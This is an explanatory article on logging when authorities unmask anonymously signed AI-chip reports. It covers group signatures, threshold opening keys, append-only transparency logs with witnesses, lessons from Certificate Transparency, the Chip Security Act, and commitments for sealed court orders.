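# Public records of when authorities unmask an anonymous AI chip

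## What it means to unmask a chip, and why it leaves no trace

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts where the most powerful ones may go, and its officials want ways to check on a chip long after it is sold. One way is for the chip to send a chip report, a signed statement about its configuration, location or activity. An owner might accept such checks but still object to having the chip's name on every report, because anyone who collected the named reports could learn how many chips the company runs, where they are and when it bought more.

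Cryptography can keep a chip's owner anonymous until an authority has a reason to identify the chip. The chip signs each report without revealing which chip it is, but the authority holds a secret key that can identify the sender of any report. Using that key is called an opening, and the body (or group of bodies) able to use it is the opening authority.

But somebody can also unmask a chip without a reason. An opening is a calculation that the authority can do in private, and neither the chip's owner nor the public can detect it. Several designs try to fix this with opening records, which are public entries stating that someone requested, approved or carried out an opening. This is difficult because of how the cryptography works.

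### How a chip signs a report

A chip creates a digital signature with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key comes with a certificate in which the manufacturer ties it to the chip's serial number. To send a report, the chip composes a message containing, for example, its firmware version, the time, and a random number that the recipient has just supplied. It then computes a signature from the message and the private key. The recipient checks the signature against the message and the public key, and the check passes only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. The random number stops anyone from passing off last month's report as today's.

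Chips have printed serial numbers, but a key is a more reliable identifier because stickers can be moved from one machine to another. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for machines that had already gone to China. A replica cannot answer a fresh challenge with the real chip's key. The real chip could still answer from China over the internet, so some location checks also time the reply. Avellar and Grunewald rate such timing checks as feasible within about a year, partly because chips already have the signing features, known as attestation, that the checks need.

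A signed report provides little evidence if the chip's owner can extract the private key used to sign it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that signs claims about what the chip does. An attempt to break in would wipe the key. They want the enclosure to withstand attacks by states, but acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

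An ordinary signature reveals which chip made it. The recipient needs the right public key to check the signature, and the certificate on that key carries the chip's serial number. Leaving the certificate off barely helps, because someone with a list of 200,000 public keys can try them all in about twenty seconds, at roughly a tenth of a millisecond each. Using code names in place of serial numbers is only slightly better. All of a chip's reports still check against the same key, so they can be linked, and one slip that connects the code name to a company exposes every one of them.

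Manufacturers could instead give every chip the same private key. That would hide each chip among the others, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could impersonate any of them, and nobody could tell which chip the key came from.

### Hiding one chip among many

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed a better tool, the group signature, in 1991. A single public key serves the whole group, and a valid signature shows that some member signed without showing which one. Each chip receives its own credential when it joins, containing its identity and tied to a secret that only the chip holds. In a common construction, signing then goes like this:

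1. The chip encrypts its own identity with the opening authority's public key. The result, the ciphertext, looks like random noise to anyone without the opening key.
2. The chip builds a zero-knowledge proof, which is a proof that a statement about hidden data is true and which reveals nothing else about the data. The statement here is that the signer holds a valid credential and that the ciphertext contains the identity in that credential.
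3. The chip binds the proof to the message, so that nobody can cut it off and attach it to a different report, and sends all three parts together.

The recipient checks the proof against the group's public key and learns only that a genuine chip is reporting. The proof also protects the authority, because without it a doctored chip could encrypt gibberish or the serial number of another company's chip. The authority would then find nothing, or accuse the wrong company, when it later opened the report.

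The encryption itself can be simple. Many group signatures build on a textbook method called ElGamal, which works in a number system where raising a value to a power is easy and undoing it is infeasible. Everyone knows a starting value *g*. The opening authority picks a secret *x* and publishes *h* = *g*ˣ. A chip with identity ID picks a fresh random number *r* and sends two values:

c₁ = gʳ and c₂ = ID · hʳ

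To open the report, the authority raises c₁ to the power *x* and divides c₂ by the result. Since c₁ˣ = gʳˣ = hʳ, the mask cancels and ID is left over. The chip picks a new *r* every time, so two reports from the same chip look unrelated to everyone else. (Real schemes add defences against people who feed the authority doctored ciphertexts, but the core is this one division.)

Several parties can share the role of opening authority. For example, five parties, called key holders, can each hold a share of *x*, constructed so that any three of them can compute c₁ˣ together but any two learn nothing about *x*. Each of the three raises c₁ to the power of its own share, and a simple formula combines the results into c₁ˣ, so nobody has to assemble *x* itself.

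Suppose, as an invented example, that 200,000 chips send anonymous reports as one group. Five key holders share the opening key, and any three of them can open a report. If they open 40 reports in an ordinary year, they identify at most one chip in 5,000 that year. Ten different groups of three key holders could open any given report.

### Why decryption leaves nothing behind

Signing and decrypting both use a secret key, but misusing a signing key leaves evidence. A thief who copies a chip's ordinary signing key gains nothing until they send a false report. The recipient can keep that report, compare it with the chip's other reports and notice that the chip seems to be in two countries at once.

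Decryption leaves no trace because it can be done privately on a copy of the ciphertext. The recipient of the report already has a copy, and anyone who stored the network traffic may have one too. Decrypting a copy doesn't change the archived original, which still passes its check, and no counter records the decryption. The chip isn't involved and may have been scrapped years before.

Key-use logs and proofs of correct opening are weak traces of unmasking. The machine that stores the opening key may well log each use, but the log belongs to the people whose actions it is meant to record, and it misses any use of a copy of the key on a laptop. Many group signature schemes also let the opener prove that it named the right chip. This protects owners against false accusations but doesn't expose secret openings, because the opener can choose not to produce the proof.

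Splitting the key helps more. In the invented example, an opening takes three parties, so at least three parties know about it and any of them might talk, which is an improvement over a lone official with a key. But splitting the key only adds potential witnesses and doesn't create a record. If the three agree to keep quiet, everyone else knows no more than if a lone official had done it in secret.

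The consequences of unmasking a chip sometimes reveal that it has happened, for instance when investigators turn up at a data centre that had no reason to expect them. But an agency can credit a tip-off, and many uses of the knowledge, such as drawing on it in a trade negotiation or passing it privately to a competitor, involve no visible act.

This gets worse over time, because a stored report can be decrypted for as long as a copy of the matching key exists. Changing the key protects only future reports, so an owner who has been anonymous for ten years can lose their anonymity for that whole period in an afternoon without finding out.

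A better encryption scheme alone can't ensure that unmasking a chip leaves a trace. If the key holders can compute the chip's identity on their own machines from what they already hold, nobody outside can tell whether they did. The record therefore has to come from a step other than decryption. Either a rule requires the key holders to file an entry in a transparency log, a public list from which entries can't be removed, or the system withholds something they need for decryption until the entry is there.

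### The misuses that a record should expose

"Misuse" covers several rather different things here, and they are not equally easy to catch.

- An employee of a key holder opens a report out of curiosity, perhaps because a data centre has been in the news. There is no order and no plan behind it. Nosiness of this sort is probably the easiest to discourage, since the person gains little and a required entry with a stated reason makes the act embarrassing.
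- Somebody opens reports for commercial advantage. Knowing which reports come from one company's chips shows how fast it is growing and where. The sensitivity isn't hypothetical: Avellar and Grunewald note that the United States already keeps its electronic export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. When the chips stand in one country and the opening authority in another, the line between commercial spying and the ordinary kind gets thin.
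- The key holders open reports in bulk. An honest year in the invented example is 40 decryptions, which is a few milliseconds of computing. At the same speed a trio could open one report from every one of the 200,000 chips in about a minute. Cost puts no brake on this, so any limit has to come from rules, from hardware or from the fear of discovery.
- An opening goes beyond its order. A court approves the opening of reports from one building in the first week of March, and the key holders carry on into April, or take in the tenant next door. Every single opening then has a genuine order behind it. To catch this, a reader needs to know what the order allowed as well as how many openings took place.
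- A thief uses stolen key shares. In the example the thief needs three, which is a serious obstacle, but a thief who gets them won't be filing entries. The result is an off-log opening: one without any opening record.

The thief is a difficult case for the whole idea, because a record directly exposes misuse only by people who feel bound to write in it or who cannot unmask a chip without doing so. It helps only indirectly against anyone else. If an agency acts on knowledge that it could have got only by unmasking a chip, and the log has no matching entry, the gap is suspicious. But somebody has to notice the gap and rule out every innocent source of the same knowledge.

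Preventing misuse and detecting it are different, and it is easy to think a system does one when it does the other. Splitting the key among five holders prevents misuse because two corrupt holders cannot open a report. Destroying old keys on a schedule also prevents misuse. A public record alone does not. Three corrupt holders can still open any report they like, and the record, if they are obliged to make one, affects what happens to them afterwards.

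Prevention is better than a record where it works, because a log entry can't undo the harm to an owner whose expansion plans have reached a rival. But a machine can enforce only rules that its designers could specify in advance. It can check that three key holders agreed and that a judge's signature is valid. A person has to judge whether the stated reason was a pretext or the order was far too broad, usually later and with more facts. Removing the opening key would prevent this abuse entirely, but it would also leave no way to trace the one chip whose extracted credential is producing forged reports. As long as there are good reasons to keep the power, some of its abuse will look proper when it happens, and records are the tool for dealing with that abuse afterward.

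### Where things stand in December 2026

A system that lets chips report anonymously, and logs each time authorities unmask one, is still only a proposal. No government or company has announced that it runs such a system for AI chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a related design, also only on paper, that would merge many chips' detailed claims into one general statement, for example that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figures.

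The tracking that exists, or may soon exist, has names attached. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States who rent out AI computing must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to catch the smuggling of advanced chips, would be a larger step.

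Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025 and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors its Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026; The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0. By July, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill was going to include the chip bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks. That matters because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

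The last approval came on 3 December 2026 from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and had not previously signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Faisal wrote the next day that the final text of the defence package was still to come, possibly within the week, so its exact wording on chips remains unsettled. The most recent detailed version is Huizenga's amendment to the House defence bill, dated 28 June 2026 and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026).

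Under that June text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that go abroad. The term is broad. It takes in periodic on-site audits, assurances from a trusted company with US headquarters, and location checks that time a chip's replies to a known server, and Commerce may accept other methods too. Chips inside the United States fall outside the requirements. The text also gives Commerce three powers that bear directly on identification:

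- It may verify the ownership and location of an exported chip, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate".
- It may keep a registry with the location and current end-user of each exported chip.
- It may demand the information for that registry from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

The registry is optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this because such records would help current enforcement and could later help verify an international treaty. Rehman, a self-described non-lawyer, read the March version, but the June text supports the reading that the registry is optional, since it says "may". The March passage that Rehman quotes would also require Commerce to make companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached anyone barred from having it.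 In the June text, this requirement is only something the final rule "may include".

This needs no group signature because nothing in it is anonymous. An official who wants to know where a chip is would look it up. The look-up replaces the opening of a signature, and it is as invisible to outsiders as a decryption.

The June text of the bill does not require any public record of how Commerce uses these powers. It does require reports to Congress, but these cover which mechanisms Commerce plans to propose, what research could improve them, and how it will phase them in. The reports must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Commerce must also give congressional committees 30 days' notice before it waives the requirements. No provision requires a count of location checks or registry look-ups, or notice to an owner whose chip Commerce has checked.

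The surrounding law also favours confidentiality. The June text applies section 1761(h), the confidentiality rule in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An older export statute, quoted by the D.C. Circuit in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), kept information about licence applications from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce found that releasing it was in the national interest. Rules like these exist to protect exporters' business secrets, which publishing only a yearly total of look-ups would hardly threaten.

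Commerce could still add a rule requiring a log of each use of the registry, if someone asks for one during the public consultation. The June text gives the department 270 days after enactment to propose regulations and a year to make them final, and requires it to consult the public, including privacy and security experts, during that process.

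## How an append-only log of openings works

A transparency log relies on hash functions to stop its operator from quietly changing old entries. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, called a hash, that is usually 32 bytes long. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An authority that publishes the hash of a court order today can't swap in a different order next year, because the new text wouldn't match the published hash.

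### What an opening record could contain

Opening records have no standard format, since nobody runs such a log. In the invented example of 200,000 chips and five key holders, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Misuse it could help to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2027, 10:05 | An opening before its order or after the order expired |
| Requester | Export enforcement office, case 2027-018 | A request from a body with no power to make one |
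| Legal basis | Court order, code 4 | An opening without grounds |
| Number of reports | 3 | Bulk opening |
| Hash of the order | A 32-byte value | An order that somebody rewrote afterwards |
| Date of disclosure | 9 March 2028 | An order that stays secret indefinitely |

The entry leaves out the owner's name, because publishing it would unmask the chip to everybody, but this means owners can't search the log for their own names. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) proposed a log of decryption requests with two options for its entries. An entry can contain a hash of the encrypted message, which lets whoever created the message recognise it and learn that somebody has asked to decrypt it. Or it can contain a value that nobody can match to a particular message, so that readers can count decryptions but can't tell which messages were decrypted.

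Honest chip owners would prefer the first option. They could keep a copy of every report their chips send, hash the encrypted part of each one and look for matches. But a smuggler could do the same and learn of the investigation the day it began, so an authority would probably insist on the second option, or on a delay before the hashes are published.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda faced a similar trade-off when he added a log to a server where people look up each other's encryption keys. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (2025), he calls the design of the entry the most important part of deploying a log. Monitors, who check the entries for improper ones, need enough detail to find the ones that concern them, but too much detail harms privacy. Mistakes are also permanent, because the operator can't delete an entry. That is a good reason to record the legal basis as a code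 instead of in a free-text box, where a hurried official might type a suspect's name.

The authority could record an opening when somebody requests it, when a court approves it, or when the key holders carry it out. If the record is written only at the last stage, the people writing it already have what they wanted and may be tempted to skip it. Ryan's design logs the request first. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols*, by Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, analyses a design that also does this, in which the key holders act only after seeing the request in the log. Such a log overstates the number of openings because some requests fail, but owners can accept an overcount more easily than an undercount.

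If every stage had a linked record, readers could see how often courts refuse requests and spot cases where authorities got approval to open three reports but opened thirty. Writing these records would take little work. In the invented example, 40 openings in an ordinary year would add 120 entries to the log, plus a few for refused requests.

### Turning eight entries into one hash

Suppose the log has eight entries, d0 to d7. The operator can condense them into a single hash by building a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two hashes below it. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the formulas as part of version 2 of the rules for Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates.

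Leaf hash: Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ)

Node hash: N = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes end to end. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, someone could present two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

```
                    root
              /              \
          N03                  N47
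        /     \              /     \
     N01       N23        N45       N67
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   L0   L1   L2   L3    L4   L5   L6   L7
```

N03 covers entries 0 to 3, N45 covers entries 4 and 5, and the root depends on all eight entries. Changing d2 changes L2, and with it N23, N03 and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed snapshot is called a checkpoint.

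A reader who has the checkpoint and the text of d5 may want evidence that d5 is really in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: L4, N67 and N03. The reader then works up the tree:

1. L5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5)
2. N45 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. N47 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

If the last value equals the root in the checkpoint, d5 is in the log. Faking a match would require two different inputs with the same hash.

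A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log only added to an earlier one. Say the reader kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries. The operator sends N03, N45 and N67, and the reader does two calculations:

- old root = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45)
- new root = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67))

Both results have to match the checkpoints. Both calculations use the same N03 and N45, so the first six entries are identical in the two versions, and N67 covers the two new entries. If the operator had altered d2 between the checkpoints, no single value of N03 would produce both roots.

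The proofs grow slowly because doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes (640 bytes at 32 bytes each), and a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

An opening log is small enough to check in full. A few hundred entries a year, at perhaps 500 bytes each, take up less space than one phone photo. A journalist could download the whole log every month, recompute the root and compare the entries with last month's copy. Compact proofs are mainly useful to small devices, such as a key holder's sealed hardware, that can store one root and little else. For everyone else, the main problems are missing entries and logs that exist in more than one version.

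### Missing entries

A Merkle tree can only provide evidence about the entries it contains. If three key holders open a report without logging it, every root and proof is still correct, so some designs block decryption until an entry exists.

Some other omissions are easier to catch, such as when an operator accepts a record, issues a signed receipt and then leaves the record out of the log. Anyone with the receipt can ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't supply one, the receipt is evidence against the operator. IETF's *RFC 9943* describes a general log of signed statements that issues such receipts. Its stated scope is software supply chains, but the design doesn't depend on what the statements are about, so an opening log could probably reuse it.

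The operator might also show an owner last month's checkpoint, which is genuine but lacks the newest entries. Valsorda's first version of the keyserver had this gap. Valsorda later pointed out that monitors can close it with about 15 lines of code that check how recent the checkpoint is. If an operator refuses access altogether, Cheval and colleagues advise the people refused to assume that somebody has decrypted their data.

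### How a split view works

A split view means showing different versions of the log to different readers. Suppose the hypothetical log has 120 entries, the key holders' equipment won't decrypt anything without a log entry, and the log's operator is secretly helping an agency.

1. The operator adds entry 121, which records the opening of 5,000 reports from one company. It signs a checkpoint for this version and shows it only to the key holders.
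2. The operator also writes a different entry 121, for a routine opening of one report. It signs a second checkpoint and shows that one to the public.
3. The key holders check that their version extends the old log of 120 entries, and it does. The public runs the same check on the other version, which also passes.
4. The operator adds every later entry to both versions, so each group keeps receiving valid consistency proofs.

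If the operator shows two groups of readers different versions of the log, neither group can find anything wrong by looking only at its own version. But the operator must keep the groups apart permanently, because the roots of the two versions will never match again. If a reader from one group sees the other group's checkpoint, the operator's signatures on different roots for the same number of entries prove the fraud, and the operator can't disown them.

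Laurie and colleagues concede that a log operator can defeat their auditing methods this way, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users of an opening log would then have to trust one more body that might be working with the authority.

Ryan recognises that the attack also defeats a device that decrypts only after seeing a log entry, because the device might be following a private version of the log. Ryan proposes that the device regularly sign its current root together with a fresh value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing stock exchange figure. Readers can then check that the device and the public are following the same log, and the fresh value stops the operator from reusing an old signature.

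### Comparing checkpoints

Readers can also compare their checkpoints with each other. A root is 64 characters long in the usual notation, which is short enough to print in an official gazette or read over the phone. An opening log would have few enough regular readers to make this realistic, provided they remember to compare.

The comparison has to happen somewhere the operator doesn't control. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, note that every earlier transparency system relies on an outside bulletin board, a blockchain or a separate channel between its users. Their design uses contact lists, such as those in a messaging app. Users send their contacts signed copies of what they received through the suspect server, and occasionally meet a contact in person to confirm a new key. Either everyone ends up with the same data or at least one honest user gets proof of the server's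 misconduct. The design isn't ready to deploy because it assumes that every user is online in every round. It also suits chip owners poorly, since they are more likely to be competitors than contacts. They could compare copies through a trade association instead, which would be much simpler.

Comparing checkpoints won't expose a record that is missing from every version of the log. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) built a formal model of Certificate Transparency to test whether it always identifies the parties responsible for a false certificate. The basic system does so only if the log is run honestly, and that condition remains even when readers compare what they see.

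### Witnesses

A witness makes the comparison part of publishing the log. It is an independent party that signs the log's current state after checking that the log only grew. The current specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, lays out the exchange:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
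2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the stated size with its own records.
3. The witness verifies the consistency proof. If both checkpoints have the same size, their roots must be identical.
4. The witness saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its own signature with the time, known as a cosignature.

The witness has to check and save in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the witness could sign the larger log but end up with the smaller one on record, and the operator could then replace the entries in between.

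A witness stores one checkpoint per log and doesn't need to read the entries, so it costs very little to run. It also can't tell a proper opening from an improper one. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the companion specification, defines a cosignature to mean that this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at that time. The specification recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature method that resists quantum computers, for new deployments. An opening log should probably use it, since readers may need to rely on old entries for decades.

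Readers accept a checkpoint only if it carries enough cosignatures, and that number is easy to set too low. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and every reader requires *k* cosignatures. A split view needs *k* cosignatures for each of the two versions, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does.

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
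|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 2 |

The 3-of-10 rule fails even when every witness is honest, because the operator can show one version of the log to three witnesses and another version to three others.

Valsorda's keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to a Google team, the privacy company Mullvad and Geomys, Valsorda's own firm. Geomys also runs the keyserver, so it could show one version of the log to Google and another to Mullvad, and cosign both itself. Each version would then have two cosignatures, even though Valsorda writes that readers are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. The rule still protects users from a thief who has stolen only the log's signing key. That may be enough for a demonstration, but it wouldn't be enough for an opening log, where the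 operator is one of the parties under suspicion.

One solution is for monitors to require more cosignatures than other readers do. If the key holders' equipment accepts cosignatures from 3 of 10 witnesses and monitors require 8, the two sets must share at least one witness, so a split view would again require a dishonest witness. The witness specification allows for monitors needing extra cosignatures, but its April 2026 text does not define how they would get them. An opening log would also need witnesses in several countries, since a government might be able to order witnesses on its own territory to sign a second version.

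Public witnesses are still fairly new. The Witness Network project keeps an open list of logs, which participating witnesses load automatically. In April 2026 Google was running witnesses for development and for staging (final testing before release), and was still preparing one for production. Valsorda's 2-of-3 rule includes the development witness, which Google warns people not to rely on for anything. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page also lists a testing witness, which the company plans to support until December 2029.

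Append-only logs themselves have a longer track record. Google's Go Checksum Database lists a hash for every version of each software module that Google's download service for the Go programming language has handled. Go's standard download command checks an inclusion proof for each module before accepting it.

### What Certificate Transparency shows

Certificate Transparency provides the best evidence of how public logs work in practice. A website proves its identity with a certificate that ties its name to a public key. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue these certificates, and any of them can vouch for an impostor. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, which led to the creation of the public logs.

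An authority now submits each certificate to the logs before issuing it. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Major browsers reject a certificate with fewer than two of these timestamps, so authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue.

The browsers don't check that the operators keep their promises. Treitz found that no major browser is known to ask for an inclusion proof, partly because the request would reveal to the log's operator which sites the user visits. As a partial fix, Chrome users who opt in send Google some of the timestamps they receive, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. In Treitz's model, this kind of auditing can remove the need for an honest log. An opening log could easily do the same, because anyone who files a record can keep the receipt and later check that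 the record is in the log.

The logs have exposed misconduct. Treitz cites Symantec, a large certificate authority whose improper certificates turned up in them. But a public record doesn't help until somebody reads it, as Cloudflare discovered in 2025.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, and submitted them to public logs. Cloudflare's timeline shows no outside notice of them until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, when someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News.

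Cloudflare was slow even after that, because staff misjudged the reports that two people sent through its official channel on 2 and 3 September. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team later on 3 September, and Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next morning.

The danger was smaller than 18 months without a warning suggests. Only three of the twelve certificates were still in force when the news broke, the oldest dating from May. Fina had already revoked the other nine, five of them within about half an hour. It described the certificates as internal tests and told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices don't trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate it.

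Cloudflare operates public logs and sells a monitoring service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates, so it was about as well placed as anyone to notice these. It names three failures of its own: its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filters couldn't handle the number of certificates it legitimately has, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because of the resulting noise. It also calls the discovery lucky. Most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs and they would have worked just as well in those programs.

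Specialist monitoring services aren't fully reliable either. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic study of them, comparing five services with the contents of 88 logs for about three million certificates. Sun, Lin and colleagues report in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that recent studies found five popular services that can't always return every certificate for a domain. They built a tool that sends the same query to several monitors and looks for disagreements. In a 52-day trial covering 8.26 million certificates and six monitors, they found 14 potential flaws in the monitors' design or implementation. A monitoring service can therefore fail to report a false certificate to the domain's owner even when the certificate is in a log. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, also describes this weakness.

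An opening log would avoid many of these problems because it would be small. One person could read a few hundred opening records in an afternoon. Certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Treitz, and nobody can look through those without software, which may have bugs.

Judging the records would be harder. Cloudflare could tell the Fina certificates were improper as soon as it looked, because it knows which certificates it has ordered. A chip owner never orders an opening, and many openings will be proper. An owner who reads that a court approved the opening of three reports can't tell from the entry alone whether the approval was justified, or even whether the reports were its own.

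## Sealed orders: committing now and disclosing later

Publishing the record of an opening immediately may warn the smuggler it concerns, who can then move the chips. If the record stays secret permanently, nobody outside the authority can check whether the opening was proper. The usual solution is to publish in two stages. On the day of the opening, the authority publishes a value that fixes the order's text without revealing it. It publishes the text once secrecy no longer matters.

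*Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2024) applies this idea to a problem very similar to unmasking chips. It proposes an anonymity network based on Tor, which hides where its users connect from. If the police suspect a user of a crime, a consortium of independent parties can reveal the user's identity to the investigators alone, but it has to log every request and decision. The public sees a general overview of the log immediately and the full details after a delay, so investigators write each justification knowing that everyone can eventually read it.

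Seldom's users can stop using the network if they notice a pattern of abuse in the log, but a chip owner with a legal duty to send reports has to keep sending them. Late disclosure therefore has to be more dependable for chips than it is in Seldom, where it depends on the consortium that approves the requests, decrypts the identities and also maintains the log.

A plain hash of the court order, as in the invented log entry, fixes the text but may not hide it. In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012), the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith notes that US applications to record which numbers a phone calls are mostly standard wording with a paragraph or two of facts. If orders to open chip reports were equally predictable, a smuggler could fill in the standard form with their own reports, hash each version and look for a match in the log. Trying every set of three from a thousand reports would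 take under three minutes at a million hashes a second. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) guards against the same attack on account balances, which also fall within a range small enough to search. Mixing a fresh random number into the published value prevents the attack and turns the value into a commitment.

### A commitment in small numbers

*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* compares a commitment to a lockbox.

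The 2022 paper on what US authorities can force people to reveal describes a commitment as a locked box with its own key. Once a message is inside, nobody can read it (the *hiding* property) or change it (the *binding* property). Whoever has the key can open the box in front of others and convince them that it always held that message.

The Pedersen commitment does this with one line of arithmetic:

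C = gᵐ · hʳ

The two starting values *g* and *h* are public. The message *m* is a number, in practice the hash of the order, and *r* is a new random number that the authority picks each time. The authority publishes C and keeps *m* and *r* secret. To disclose the order, it publishes the text and *r*, and anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with C.

Small numbers show why this works. Let *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, and after each multiplication keep only the remainder from dividing by 23. The powers of both numbers then repeat after 11 steps, so *m* and *r* run from 0 to 10. A judge who wants to commit to message 5 picks *r* = 4 and calculates:

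1. 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12.
3. 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16.

The judge publishes 16. A smuggler with unlimited computing power could list every combination that produces 16:

| Message *m* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number *r* | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Each message appears exactly once. Since the judge was equally likely to pick any *r*, no one can learn anything from the number 16 about which message is real, even with a faster computer. Cryptographers call this perfect hiding.

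The same table shows how a judge who committed to message 5 could cheat by later claiming that it was message 6, with *r* = 8. Finding that alternative is easy with numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long it requires the number *x* for which *h* = gˣ. (In the example *x* is 8, because 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 3.) No publicly known method finds *x* at that size on an ordinary computer in any useful time, though a large quantum computer could. The authority also mustn't choose *h* itself, since it could pick *x* first, compute *h* from it and then cheat at will. Deriving *h* from the hash of a public phrase is safer.

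No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because perfect hiding requires every possible message to fit the published value, while perfect binding requires that only one does. Pedersen's commitment is perfectly hiding. The ElGamal encryption that hides a chip's identity is perfectly binding instead, because it also publishes gʳ, which determines *r* and thus the message. A future computer could therefore read the message.

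Perfect hiding is the better choice for a public log, because anyone can copy the entries today and attack them in forty years. Binding has to hold only until the authority discloses the order. After that, readers have the true text, so a forged alternative would not deceive them. The exception is an order that stays sealed for decades, because its binding has to last as long as the seal.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, also want perfect hiding for the most sensitive uses, partly because it might win over risk-averse officials. They name Pedersen's scheme as an option, but their prototype hashes the document together with a 256-bit random string, which is sound for everyday use but doesn't provide perfect hiding.

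### Who posts what

Frankle and colleagues designed their system for the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the US law under which investigators obtain data about users from technology companies. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders behind such requests and forbid the company to tell the user. In the design, everyone involved posts to an append-only log as the case proceeds:

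| Event | What goes on the log | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| A judge issues an order | A commitment to the order and the date its seal ends | A judge approves an opening |
| An agency sends a request to a company | A commitment to the request and a proof that it matches a judge's order | The agency sends reports to the key holders |
| The company hands over data | A commitment to the data and a proof that the order covers it | The key holders identify the chips |

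The end date of the seal is the only detail a judge must publish in readable form. Judges could add more, such as the type of crime or the kind of data. The design grew out of Smith's proposal for a one-page public cover sheet with these facts, plus the agency's name and whether the request renews an earlier one.

Before handing anything over, the company checks the judge's signature on the order and looks for the agency's matching commitment in the log. Frankle and colleagues had in mind a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their design, a forger would also need a commitment posted by a judge, and without one the proof of a match would fail publicly.

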